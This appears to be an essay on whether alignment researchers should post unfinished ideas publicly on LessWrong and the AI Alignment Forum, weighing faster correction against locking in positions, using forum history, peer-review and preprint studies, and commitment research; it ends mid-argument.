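# Posting unfinished alignment ideas in public: early criticism and the risk of fixing a position too soon

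## What it means to think in public about alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, even when the systems become more capable than their overseers. Research ranges from experiments on existing language models to conceptual questions, such as what it means for a machine to have a goal, or how people could check an AI system's work when they can't fully understand it.

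Much of the conceptual work on alignment first appeared on two connected websites: LessWrong, a long-running discussion site about reasoning, and the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site that the LessWrong team built for specialists. Established members can publish posts immediately, without peer review, so researchers often post ideas they are still working out. They disagree about whether this helps or harms their thinking.

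### Why the work went to forums

In the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ (2018), Oliver Habryka and his colleagues, who built the site, wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that a forum promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. They counted only 50 to 100 people in the field, scattered across universities, companies and non-profits with quite different approaches, and thought no existing site could host a conversation among all of them.

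The AI Alignment Forum's revised 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the basic questions or methods. This probably matters more than speed, because a journal referee judges a paper by standards that a field already shares, and the Forum's team hoped that discussion there would produce such standards.

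The team welcomed unfinished ideas. Its rule of thumb was that researchers could post or comment with any thought they would mention to a colleague in the lab or to someone at a workshop. In 2021 the team also hoped that the Forum would serve as "the archive and library of the field". These aims are in some tension, because a post keeps its author's name and date, and other people can link to it long after they would have forgotten a remark at a workshop.

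There was clearly some demand for discussion of unfinished ideas. Before the forum launched, its team asked 34 people invited to the beta how often they wanted to see various kinds of content, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of methods and background assumptions 4.1. The survey covered only invitees, so it is weak evidence about researchers who preferred to stay away.

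### From 2015 to the present

In March 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that then worked mainly on the mathematical theory of alignment, opened the Forum's predecessor, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (Agent Foundations Forum for short). According to the launch post, *New forum for MIRI research*, one reason for leaving LessWrong was that academics MIRI sent there had wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory.

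The comments under that launch post include a small example of public correction. The new site's rules had discouraged anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise. A commenter pointed out that this seemed to rule out the informal work that precedes formalising, and an organiser narrowed the rule to discourage only "non-technical philosophizing". A larger objection in the same thread, that MIRI was wrong to put theory so far ahead of practice, persuaded people much less.

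According to the *AI Alignment Forum* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the LessWrong team announced a beta of AlignmentForum.org on 10 July 2018 and launched it on 29 October to replace an older site. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta* (2018), Raymond Arnold explains that the old site was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. It also covered only one approach to alignment, and the team wanted researchers taking other approaches to use the same site.

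During the beta, participants in a MIRI summer programme spent a day turning ideas they had been thinking about into posts, to get them used to posting. The year before, the organisers had got about two posts. This time they got so many that readers complained. Several said that the posts were hard to digest and that each would have drawn more discussion if they had been spread out. Participants also commented on one another's posts less than the organisers had hoped. Posting early is not enough to get criticism, because people also have to find time to read the posts.

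*Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) explains that everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment, and that Forum members can promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum. The team imported the old forum's content and shut the old site down. By 2021, the AI Alignment Forum team counted several hundred contributors, about two thousand posts and about nine thousand comments, an average of four or five comments per post.

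Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that now runs both sites, reported in its fundraising appeal at the end of 2025 that almost twice as many people had visited LessWrong that year as in previous years. The volume of new submissions had more than tripled, though much of it was AI-written text that broke the site's rules. Lightcone also reprinted a comment in which Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on earlier grants to the organisation, called the two sites the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of things like safety research agendas.

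In response to an influx of machine-written text, the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) requires authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block, because readers take a post as testimony of what its author believes and may ask the author to defend it. The case for posting early depends on this, since criticism can correct an author only if the author holds the view under criticism. The worry about fixing a position too soon also depends on it, because authors can become attached only to views that readers attribute to them.

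### The formats

A *post* has its own page and title, with threaded *comments* below it. Many authors begin a post by saying how confident they are. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score, called *karma*, determines how visible each one is. Votes by Alignment Forum members also produce a separate karma score, so LessWrong readers can compare the specialists' rating with everyone's. LessWrong's developers also added a second vote, which the EA Forum later adopted, for whether the voter agrees with a comment. This vote doesn't affect karma, so readers can make a useful objection more visible without endorsing it.

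A *sequence* is a series of posts in which later ones build on earlier ones. The Alignment Forum opened with several, including *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. The team published about one post a day and asked researchers for feedback as the posts came out. A *quick take* (formerly "shortform") is a short, informal entry that readers hold to a lower standard than a full post. An *open thread* is a shared page for remarks that *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026) describes as "worth saying, but not worth its own post".

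The remaining two formats are used before and after publication. A *shared draft* is an unpublished text with a link that lets chosen people comment or edit. In the *yearly review*, members reread posts from an earlier year and vote on which have proved most valuable, so a post is judged again after the first reactions have faded.

Karma is a poor guide to whether an idea is right. In November 2025, Lightcone hosted 41 writers who each published a blog post every day. Lightcone reports that their posts on LessWrong averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's that month. Writing fast evidently did not hurt their reception, though these were people keen enough to pay for a month of daily writing. An upvote means that a reader found something worth seeing, whether or not anybody checked the argument.

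### Two claims

The arguments for and against posting early rest on different claims. Both compare what happens if an author posts a half-finished idea now with what happens if the same author waits until the idea seems finished.

The correction claim is that posting an unfinished idea gets its errors found and fixed sooner, and with less work, than waiting does. This would be false if critics stayed silent, or argued about wording and missed the flaw. It would also be false if the author would have caught the flaw alone just as soon, or if answering comments on passages already due to be cut took as much time as the early warning saved.

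The attachment claim is that posting an idea now makes its author revise it less than if they had waited, counting any changes they would have made in private. The claim would be false if authors who posted early gave up their mistakes at least as readily as they would have otherwise, perhaps because they had never presented the idea as finished.

Both claims can be true at once, and then the sizes matter. Suppose an idea contains one serious flaw. Let *p* be the chance that somebody, the author included, finds it within a year, and let *q* be the chance that the author revises the idea once the flaw has come to light. The chance of ending the year with a corrected idea is *p* × *q*. The correction claim implies a higher *p* for the author who posts, and the attachment claim a lower *q*. Posting early comes out ahead when

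*q*(post) / *q*(wait) > *p*(wait) / *p*(post).

If the chance of finding the flaw were 0.8 after posting and 0.4 after waiting (both figures are invented), the right-hand side would be one half, and posting would be better unless it cut the author's willingness to revise by half or more. This leaves out the effort the work takes and the damage a flawed post can do if other people build on it before the correction arrives.

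Both claims are hard to test because nobody can observe the same author both posting an idea early and waiting. Comparing authors who post early with those who wait isn't enough, because people who post rough ideas may not mind being wrong in public. If so, they would revise a lot anyway, which would hide any attachment that posting caused. Randomly assigning authors to post or wait would avoid this problem.

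### Lock-in and justified persistence

Critics are often wrong, so an author may be justified in keeping a criticised claim. The attachment claim is therefore about *lock-in*, which means keeping a position because one has stated it, beyond what the evidence and arguments support. *Justified persistence*, which can look the same to an observer, means keeping a criticised position because the reasons for it still outweigh the criticism.

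In March, two hypothetical researchers, Hale and Ortiz, each post the claim that punishing a language model for lying mostly teaches it to lie where nobody can check. In May, a critic reports an experiment in which punished models became more honest. Both researchers keep the claim and reply that the experiment used only questions whose answers the graders could verify.

Hale has many test results of her own on questions that graders could not verify, and in those the punished models did lie more. The critic's experiment doesn't address those results. Ortiz had only an analogy with how schoolchildren respond to punishment. He privately thinks the experiment refutes it, and he would have dropped the claim if he had read about the experiment while drafting his post. He looked for a reply because he had already published. Hale's persistence is therefore justified even if the claim turns out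 to be false, while Ortiz is locked in and would be right only by luck if it turns out to be true.

We could tell them apart if new evidence removed the reason they both gave. Suppose a much larger experiment, using questions that graders could not verify, again finds that punished models became more honest. Hale based her view on results of that kind, so she should weaken or withdraw her claim. Ortiz can be expected to produce a new defence, because his view never depended on such results. One new defence proves little, since it might be a good one, and Hale might have sound reasons to distrust the larger experiment. A position that stays the same through several rounds while the reasons for it keep changing is much better evidence of lock-in.

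Another test compares many authors with people of similar expertise who have never posted on the subject. These readers see the same claims, supporting arguments and criticism as the authors. If the authors hold on to their claims far more often than the readers accept them, having posted may be part of the explanation. The authors may also know things about their topic that they left out of their posts, which could explain some of the difference.

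Readers can seldom tell from a real thread whether someone has good reason to keep defending a position or is locked into it. In the 2015 discussion under *New forum for MIRI research*, a critic of MIRI's approach argued that time spent on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, was probably wasted because no real system would resemble it. A researcher working with MIRI agreed that practical considerations should inform a significant part of safety research, but maintained that solutions assuming unlimited computing power were quite useful. The thread alone isn't enough to tell whether this persistence was justified or was partly lock-in, given that MIRI had just launched a public forum around the approach.

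### What waiting costs

Keeping an idea private also has drawbacks, because people who never see an argument cannot object to it. Lightcone recalls that in 2017 the field depended mostly on direct conversation with a few core researchers, around MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It estimates that learning enough from public material to contribute was then either impossible or took more than 200 hours, and that by 2020 it took 20 to 30. These figures are rough, and Lightcone cited the improvement as one reason to donate to it. They also measure only how hard the field was to enter, so they don't show how many errors went unnoticed.

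An author working in private can build on a mistake for months before anyone notices it. Showing the draft to a few colleagues shortens that time if one of them sees the problem. Authors can also become committed to an idea in private. Someone who has spent half a year on an idea, told the office about it and put it in a grant application has plenty of reasons to defend it before publishing it. The attachment claim therefore requires that people grow more attached to an idea when they post it than they would have after working on it in private for the same number of months.

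## How a public post brings correction, and when it fails to

Suppose a researcher called Lind posts a proposal for catching a language model's mistakes. A second model, built by a different company, also answers every question, and people check only the answers where the two disagree. The flaw is Lind's assumption that the models will rarely make the same mistake. Both learned from much of the same text, so they may well give the same wrong answer, which nobody would then check.

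The post will bring a correction only if somebody who knows how companies train these models reads it, notices an assumption that Lind may never have written down, and bothers to comment. Lind then has to understand the comment and change the proposal.

Any of these steps can fail. The few people who know the subject may be busy the week the post is on the front page. One may skim for the main idea and take the assumption for granted too. Another may see the flaw at once but expect someone else to point it out, or not want to spend the evening arguing. If a comment just asks whether the errors are correlated, Lind may mistake it for a question about a detail and promise to look into it. Or she may understand the objection and still keep the proposal as it was.

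A post leads to a correction only if all five steps succeed, so their chances multiply. With one potential reader and a four-in-five chance of success at each step (an invented figure), the post would lead to a correction about a third of the time. Posting in public helps with the first three steps because many people get a chance to read, notice and comment. It helps much less with the last two, which depend largely on Lind.

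### One reader can be enough

In 2017 Wei Dai, an independent researcher, argued that open online discussion filters out bad work better than journal review before publication. He was answering people who said that without peer review, academics would waste time on papers by cranks and ideas that others had already refuted. Dai replied that on a forum he could easily judge posts in his own specialty, and that for anything else he looked at the votes and other people's comments. Every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in the field, and only one of them needs to recognise a promising post to draw the others in. Because comments are public, a careless one also reflects badly on its author.

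Dai was mostly describing how a forum finds good work, but similar reasoning applies to finding flaws. Let *p* now stand for one reader's chance of spotting a particular flaw (in the previous section it was the overall chance). Each reader misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* readers judge independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one of them spots it is

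1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The figures below only illustrate the formula; nobody has measured them for alignment posts. The last column assumes that half of all flaws are invisible to everyone in the group.

| Readers | Each reader's chance of reporting the flaw | Chance that somebody reports it | With shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public readers, who always comment if they notice | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
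| 4 chosen experts, who always comment if they notice | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 40 public readers, of whom one in ten comments after noticing | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The 40 public readers do slightly better than the four experts if everyone who notices the flaw says so, and far worse if most keep quiet. About 70% of the public readers who noticed the flaw would have to comment to match the experts. If only one in ten did, the post would need about 285 readers to match them.

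The last column keeps each reader's average chance the same, but half of the flaws are invisible to every reader and each reader is twice as likely to see any of the others. The total still falls because extra readers mostly find flaws that somebody has already found, and it can't exceed 0.5 however many readers there are. It falls least in the third row because so few people report anything that their reports rarely overlap. In Lind's proposal, as in a group of critics who all learned from the same posts, a second opinion adds little if it tends to be wrong in the same places as the first.

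Some evidence suggests that reviewers tend to find the same errors. In an experiment on whether short training courses help journal reviewers, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training. That's about 29%, close to the figure invented above for the experts. The error they found most often was the same in all three papers, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. A second reviewer would therefore probably have added less than the formula suggests.

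The best reason to publish to strangers may be that they have different blind spots from the author. Tomasik (2012), in *Why I Prefer Public Conversations*, argued that comments from people an author doesn't know may be the most useful, because the author is least likely to have heard their ideas. Readers from another field are more likely to offer such unfamiliar ideas than forum regulars, who have read much the same things as the author.

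Tomasik also pointed out that people who read one author's work aren't reading somebody else's. If everyone posts more unfinished ideas, each idea gets fewer readers, and *n* falls. Dai's way of choosing what to read, which relies on votes outside one's specialty, spreads readers unevenly. They will gather around posts that others already like, while a post by an unknown author may never reach the person who could have found its flaw.

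Silence is therefore hard for an author to interpret. Suppose Lind gave her proposal a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw before she posted it, and assumed that readers would object only to a real one. If nobody objects, and a serious flaw would have had an 87% chance of being reported, she should lower her estimate to about 11.5%. If that chance was 18%, she should lower it only to about 45%. She usually can't tell which case she is in.

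### Why a reader would bother

Some of the people who replied to Dai in 2017 doubted that enough competent readers would comment. One said that sorting out cranks takes so much effort that academics had given up on it. Another said that two anonymous reviewers had found important flaws in an article of his. He thought the same people might have ignored the article if he had only put it online. The journal had used a questionnaire to make them look for faults, and had required each of them to write a couple of pages.

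A commenter near the top of LessWrong's rankings said that getting no response to a post was very discouraging, even when the topic excited him, and wondered how a forum could reward research with status. Dai agreed that status motivated him too. He also worried that stronger rewards, such as grants based on forum discussions, might make those discussions political.

In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, Leek, Taub and Pineda (2011) used a game to study the problem of motivation. Members of six research laboratories at Johns Hopkins University played for 40 minutes, one laboratory at a time, with seven to ten players in each. At any moment a player could answer a multiple-choice problem like those in American graduate admissions tests, or review another player's answer and accept or reject it. The two players with the most accepted answers won money.

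In three of the games, reviewers were anonymous. Reviewing took up a player's time and gained them nothing, so in theory each player does best by never reviewing. In the other three games, players could see who had reviewed their answers, and each answer a player accepted raised the chance that others would accept that player's next answer by about 2%. Players in the anonymous games got no such reward and spent more of their time solving problems.

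This supports Dai's view that public reviewing can bring reviewers rewards, though the measured reward was for accepting answers. On a forum, a similar reward might make people friendlier without making them more likely to point out flaws. In the game, however, pairs of players who tended to accept each other's answers reviewed about 11% more accurately, so the reward didn't obviously harm their reviewing. Naming the reviewers changed their behavior, but Leek and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between open and anonymous reviewing.

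In the original paper on this experiment, 39% of the answers that reviewers rejected were correct, compared with 78% of those they accepted and 62% of all answers submitted. Leek (2016) later wrote in a blog post, *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn’t ready*, that accuracy "went from 39% to 78%" after review, but those figures describe two different groups of answers. The gain from reading only accepted answers was nearer 16 percentage points than 39, and even that estimate is rough because the players wrote only 666 reviews for 1,143 answers. Reviewers also only sorted good answers from bad ones and didn't correct any. Sorting is useful to a reader, but it doesn't tell an author what went wrong.

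Leek used to argue for review after publication, but changed his mind partly because a journal gets somebody to evaluate every paper submitted to it. Without that, he expected reviewing to become rarer and popularity to decide what people read. He also thought the dangers of signing a review were clearer than the benefits, since a junior researcher who criticises a senior one may suffer for it. An alignment researcher who hopes to work for someone has the same reason not to criticise that person's posts.

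In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), Dai gave readers a more selfish reason to comment. He had noticed that his best ideas came from taking part in mailing lists and forums, but he was embarrassed to tell people that his work as a researcher was mostly commenting. He decided it was a good way to do research and recommended that others try it.

He argued that people who read a post in order to comment on it quickly notice what background knowledge they lack, and learn it to avoid asking a stupid question. A contest had got him to read another researcher's recent posts, which he hadn't been following. Some objections he wrote for one thread turned out to apply much more widely, and he later expanded them into posts. Thinking about many people's work at once also let him combine their partial ideas. He gave the example of updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice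 that he developed on forums. Commenting also taught him what other researchers believed, which made it easier to explain his own ideas to them.

If this is right, critics get something out of criticising, so they don't need to be generous to do it. But the evidence is Dai's own experience, and he warned that he might be an extreme outlier in finding comments so easy to write. The fear of looking stupid can lead some readers to learn the background before commenting, and others to leave without commenting at all. Dai acknowledged that people may have to overcome such disincentives first, and suggested that organisations offer money or status to support researchers who spend most of their time commenting.

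### Questions that discussion can't settle

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, broadly agreed with the 2019 post but thought there were also good reasons for more traditional research. In many fields ideas are common, and the most useful contribution is to show that one of them works and matters. That can take much more solitary work than a comment or a post does. He also found that discussions tend to wander. Even when two researchers end up agreeing, their thread is hard for anyone else to use, while a paper presents the result compactly.

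Shah explained the difference with a city's population. People could try to estimate it by discussion, which makes better use of what they already know, or they could go out and take a census. Machine learning often offers the same choice. Researchers can debate how much a change to a model would speed up its learning, or they can build the changed model, train it and find out. (The thread went on to ask whether a hypothesis chosen after seeing the data deserves less trust.)

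Lind's proposal raises both kinds of question. A commenter can show by argument alone that two models trained on similar text might make the same mistakes. Lind could learn from this what to measure, but finding out how often the models share mistakes takes a test on several thousand questions, not more comments. If they share 2% of their mistakes, Lind was roughly right to ignore the overlap, and if they share 60%, her proposal is close to useless.

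Dai answered that people could write up the results of a discussion afterwards, and that most disagreements among traditional researchers never get resolved in public. Shah replied that people rarely do write up discussions, though he allowed that this might be fixable. A member of the LessWrong team said that he had tried several tools for condensing comment threads and found them all too clumsy. Shah also thought that computer scientists seldom resolve a disagreement just by talking it through, and that new evidence usually resolves it, after which somebody can publish the answer.

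Even so, in 2019 Shah considered commenting the better strategy for alignment, because the field seemed to need ideas more than papers. Researchers can now test many more alignment questions on real models, so his reservations probably apply to more of the field. They apply least to questions about systems that nobody can build yet, or about what a concept such as "goal" should mean, because argument is often the only way to check the answers.

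### Criticism while an idea is still cheap to change

Correction also depends on timing. In *Formative vs. summative evaluations*, LessWrong user Said Achmiz borrowed a distinction from usability engineering, which studies how easily people can use a product. Engineers do *formative evaluations* while they are still designing the product, starting as early as paper sketches, and revise the design based on what they find. Sometimes they have to throw out a lot of work and start again. They do *summative evaluations* when the product is nearly finished. In theory these can still stop a company from selling it, but Achmiz says this doesn't happen in practice.

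He argued that ideas need the same treatment. As soon as a post appears, readers should ask for examples, question the basic assumptions and find out whether they agree on what it means, before other people build on it or it grows into a sequence. In his view, starting many months later is much too late because by then a correction takes too much work.

Suppose Lind follows her first post with a second that calculates how many mistakes her method would catch, and a third that works out how few human checkers a company would then need. A critical comment on the first post might have led her to rewrite only a paragraph. If the same criticism arrives after the third, she has to redo the calculation and withdraw the staffing advice, and some readers of the third post will never see the correction.

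Achmiz also defended very short criticisms. He thought a question such as "what are some examples?" should not be compared with a complete review, because many commenters put an evaluation together from small parts. Readers are more likely to comment at all if short criticisms are welcome, since far more people will write one line than two pages.

The first reply agreed that early criticism matters but questioned how well critics can give it. Even good ideas are usually explained badly when they are new, because nobody has yet worked out where they apply or how people will misunderstand them. The commenter therefore distinguished fixable faults, such as poor presentation, from faults at the core of the idea. Early critics easily find the fixable faults, and an author can spend days responding to these without learning whether the idea works.

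The commenter thought that asking for examples usually helps more than asking for definitions. Few people can define a word accurately, even one they understand well, but anyone whose idea has some concrete basis can generally give an example. Asking Lind what counts as a "mistake" would probably lead to a poor definition and a long argument about it. But if someone asked her for ten questions that one model gets wrong and the other gets right, she would have to look for them, and might notice how many both models got wrong.

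The same commenter had helped offer prizes for solving some mathematical problems, and saw a similar difference there. His group was fairly sure of the central idea but less sure that it had stated every detail correctly. A proof would have shown that the exact statement was basically right, but a counterexample might only have exposed a badly chosen detail, unless it also ruled out all similar statements.

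Achmiz agreed that critics should separate the two kinds of fault. He added that someone who asks what a word means usually wants anything that helps them understand the subject and doesn't expect a precise definition. The two seem to have mostly agreed by the end. Achmiz's larger dispute was with another commenter, who argued that criticism can exhaust authors or waste their time on side issues, and that a forum needs some limits on it. Achmiz thought criticism should be judged only by whether it is correct and relevant, and that authors could answer a bad objection once and link to that answer afterwards. But an author can't always tell whether an objection is bad without working out an answer to it, and that work is one of the drawbacks of posting early.

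Other readers doubted the comparison with product design. One noted that usability testers put a lot of effort into guiding people towards useful feedback, which a forum author mostly can't do. In the comments on *formative vs summative evaluations*, the same reader said that some ideas take root on LessWrong despite serious early challenges because people don't listen. Achmiz partly agreed, but suspected that a lack of the right kind of feedback also contributed. Someone else asked how often the community had treated an idea as settled and later dropped it, and Achmiz replied that he had made no claim about that. His argument therefore depends on the analogy and on the plausible idea that changes become harder to make with time, and he gives no count of posts that early criticism saved.

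Another commenter thought that applying or building on some ideas tests them better than discussing them does, and suggested that posts about such ideas should state their assumptions. Achmiz liked this and described a cycle in which an author asks how to test an idea, readers suggest tests, somebody runs them, and a new post reports the results. This would address much of Shah's concern, because the discussion would lead to data instead of replacing it.

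### What happens to preprints

The best measurements of public criticism come from biology and medicine, where many researchers post *preprints*, papers put online before a journal has accepted them. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) covers all 52,736 preprints posted in 2020 on the two main sites for these fields. Only 7.3% had received a comment on the site by March 2021, after an average of seven and a half months online. Half of the comments in the study's sample had 43 words or fewer.

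Of 1,125 comments by outsiders about a preprint's content, 62% included a criticism, correction or suggestion, most often about the interpretation of results or the study's design. Fewer than 9% openly questioned a conclusion, and about 1% provided new data. These categories are broad, so a suggested reference and a fatal objection can both count as criticism. An earlier study, *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019*, used narrower categories. Of 1,366 comments by outsiders that were the only comment on a preprint, 42% included praise, 17% included criticism, and 10% reported a specific problem.

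Organised reviewers wrote much longer comments. Carneiro and colleagues identified 75 comments from groups such as journal clubs and university classes, most of them from one immunology project. Their median length was 426 words, and all but one contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. These groups may have chosen preprints that deserved more criticism, but the difference in length is so large that committing to write a review probably matters too.

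Comments on the site are also only part of the feedback authors get. *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors* surveyed 673 people who had posted preprints about COVID-19. More than half said they had received feedback, but only about 17% had received any on the preprint site itself. The rest of the feedback came by other routes, such as social media or private messages. A low count of public comments therefore doesn't show that nobody criticised the work. The same is true of forum posts whose authors have already collected comments on a private draft.

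The effect of criticism is harder to measure. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints with their later journal versions. Four people read both abstracts and judged that the conclusions had changed in a major way in 17.2% of the papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. A conclusion contradicted the earlier version in only one of the 184 papers.

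Public comments can't explain most of this, because only 28 of the 184 preprints had received any. Brierley and colleagues couldn't tell whether a change came from journal reviewers, the authors' colleagues, or the authors' own further work. Some preprints had probably been through a round of review before their authors posted them. The sample also left out papers that no journal had yet published, and those may have had the worst errors.

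Other studies found more change, partly because they counted different things. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* covered 139 studies of treatments and other measures that existed in more than one version. It found that the abstract's conclusion changed in 24% of them and that the results changed substantially in 21%, for example because an estimated effect moved by a tenth or more. *An evaluation of the preprints* looked at 60 preprints from the start of the 2022 mpox outbreak and found that some part of the methods changed in 73%, and that the abstract highlighted different results in 42%. The researchers posting these preprints were working in an emergency while new cases kept arriving, so some of the changes reflect new data rather than corrected mistakes.

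If a preprint's conclusion stays the same, the preprint may have been right, or nobody may have found its errors. The second explanation is a serious possibility when reviewers miss most major errors. The problem is worse for alignment posts, because nobody can check a claim about future systems against an answer key, as Leek and colleagues could with their players' answers.

Alignment Forum authors can probably expect more public comments than biologists get. Posts there averaged four or five comments in 2021, but a few very long threads may have raised that average while many posts got no replies. The count also includes authors' answers, thanks and side discussions as well as objections. Today's average could be quite different.

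If nobody commented on the preprints, a journal would still send them to reviewers and make the authors respond. Most forum authors lack this advantage. Many conceptual posts never go to a journal, so comments may be the only outside check they ever get. But a mistake in an argument is often quicker to fix than a mistake in an experiment. A biologist who learns that a study had too few patients may need another year to correct it, while Lind could rewrite her proposal in an afternoon if somebody pointed out the mistake and she was willing to revise.

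## How a public post can fix its author's position

A commenter has pointed out that the two models in Lind's proposal will often be wrong together. Lind could rewrite the proposal in an afternoon, but she may be reluctant to because she has already told the forum, under her own name, that it works. She is locked in if she resists the criticism only because her post is public.

### From a statement to an attachment

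Publishing could fix Lind's position in at least three ways. First, she might treat the post as evidence of what she believes. A month later, she might have forgotten how unsure she was and remember only that she chose to write it, so she assumes she had good reasons. This could happen even if nobody read the post.

She might instead see the flaw but worry about what people will think if she admits it. Readers who see her withdraw one proposal may trust the next one less, and some of them make decisions about jobs and grants. In this case, she changes her mind but not her public position. This can happen only if readers know who she is.

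Or she may run out of time. Suppose she has ten spare hours a week and spends eight of them answering comments, so she never runs the test that would show how often the models share mistakes. She might be quite willing to change her mind if she saw the result. The lost time lowers *p*, the chance that anybody finds the flaw, without at first changing *q*, her willingness to revise. Answering comments may eventually lower *q* too, because every reply adds to her arguments for one side.

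The remedies also differ. A pseudonym should help an author who fears for her reputation, although a pseudonym with years of karma carries a reputation she could lose too. It would do little for an author who has talked herself into believing the claim, and nothing for one who spends every evening replying to comments.

### "Cached Selves"

LessWrong users have discussed this worry since the site's first months. In *Cached Selves*, Salamon and Rayhawk (2009) argued that anything people say or do without obvious outside pressure can have a lasting effect on how they see themselves. Someone who says they believe a thing is liable to go on believing it, even if they were lying or a salesperson tricked them into saying it. A person who is slightly too kind about friends' poems may end up overrating the friends. Salamon and Rayhawk added that people who choose their words to attract donors or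 collaborators to a cause are liable to drift towards believing what those allies want to hear. An alignment researcher who posts partly to get funding faces much the same risk.

They listed possible remedies without recommending any. Some involve waiting, such as saying only what one wouldn't mind being consistent with, and avoiding definite claims that would be embarrassing to retract. A commenter went further and proposed a quarantine, in which one adopts a new idea only after it survives a period of observation and testing, however convincing it seems.

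Another remedy on the list counts in favour of posting. After a conversation changes their minds, people can describe themselves as people who change their opinions through conversation and reasoning, rather than as supporters of the new opinion. If Lind thinks of herself that way, her wish to be consistent makes her more likely to accept the comment. It is unclear whether many people can do this. As a rough check, Salamon and Rayhawk suggested asking whether discussions with an equally sensible friend usually end with the same difference of opinion they started with.

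The post drew on older research about commitment. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a tedious experiment had been interesting, and those who got $1 were more likely than those who got $20 to say later that it had been. Freedman and Fraser found that 19% of homeowners agreed to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign when simply asked, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a three-inch sign two weeks before. Kiesler and Sakumura (1966), in *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, paid people to act on views they already held, and the better-paid ones later resisted counter-arguments less. (Most forum authors are unpaid, which on this theory should commit them more.) These results shouldn't carry much weight on their own. A note added to *Cached Selves* in 2021 warned that most priming studies had probably failed to replicate, and that readers shouldn't adopt its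 strategies on the strength of the cited research. Priming, in which a passing cue sways someone's judgement, is a different effect, so the note doesn't settle how well the commitment experiments replicate. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) describe techniques based on those experiments as widely used, and more effective under some conditions than others. More recently than the original experiments, Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, gave 64 people €15 each and invited them to donate some of it. Those who had earlier answered a hypothetical question about donating, mostly with low figures, gave €5.38 on average, and the rest gave €7.63. This supports the general idea, but it doesn't repeat any of the original experiments, and donating money is very different from making a technical claim about language models.

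### Before and after taking a stand

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) ran an experiment closer to an author's situation. They asked 325 people about four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Some participants learned that their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them believed this person was liberal, some believed the person was conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the person's views.

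Everyone who expected such a conversation knew about it before taking a position. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts on each policy before marking their position on rating scales, and the other half marked their position first. Those who expected a conversation also signed their names and knew that their partner would see the ratings.

Trained coders then scored the written thoughts for *integrative complexity* on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing the innocent scored 3, and someone who worked out how such considerations fit together scored 5. The researchers also measured how one-sided the thoughts were by counting the liberal and conservative thoughts and dividing the larger count by the total.

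| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position marked first | One-sidedness, thoughts written first | One-sidedness, position marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

People who expected to defend their views to a stranger did the most complex thinking in the experiment if they hadn't yet taken a position. If they had, their thinking was simpler than that of people who answered anonymously. Tetlock and colleagues argue that people tried to anticipate objections before taking a stand, and afterwards looked for reasons why they had been right. Among the anonymous participants, having already taken a position made no reliable difference, so taking a position simplified people's thinking only when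 they expected to defend it.

When participants knew the views of the person they expected to meet, those who wrote down their thoughts before marking their position moved towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged 5.49 when expecting a liberal, 4.37 when expecting a conservative, and 4.80 when anonymous. Participants who marked their position first showed no significant shift.

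This suggests that an author should decide to publish early on, but wait to settle on a conclusion. Lind would think best about her proposal while she expected strangers to read it and had not yet said whether it works. At that point she could write down the considerations on both sides, then either post them as an open question or carry on until she reached an answer. The experiment counts against posting the answer first and thinking about objections when they arrive. It also gives some reason to want readers whose views the author doesn't know, because an author who knows what forum regulars believe may drift towards their view before any of them has commented.

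The experiment is limited as evidence about lock-in. Complex thoughts aren't necessarily accurate, and even the highest average complexity score was only about 2 out of 7. No participant received criticism and then had a chance to revise. People who wrote one-sided thoughts before a conversation may have been rehearsing, as a lawyer would, and might have conceded as soon as their partner made a good point. Because every accountable participant knew about the conversation in advance, the results are weak evidence about an author who settles on a view in private and only later decides to publish it.

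### What a reversal tells an audience

Lind may be right to fear for her reputation even if her readers are perfectly fair. Suppose an able researcher answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time. Readers initially think Lind is equally likely to be either. She studies the question twice, independently, and reports her answer each time.

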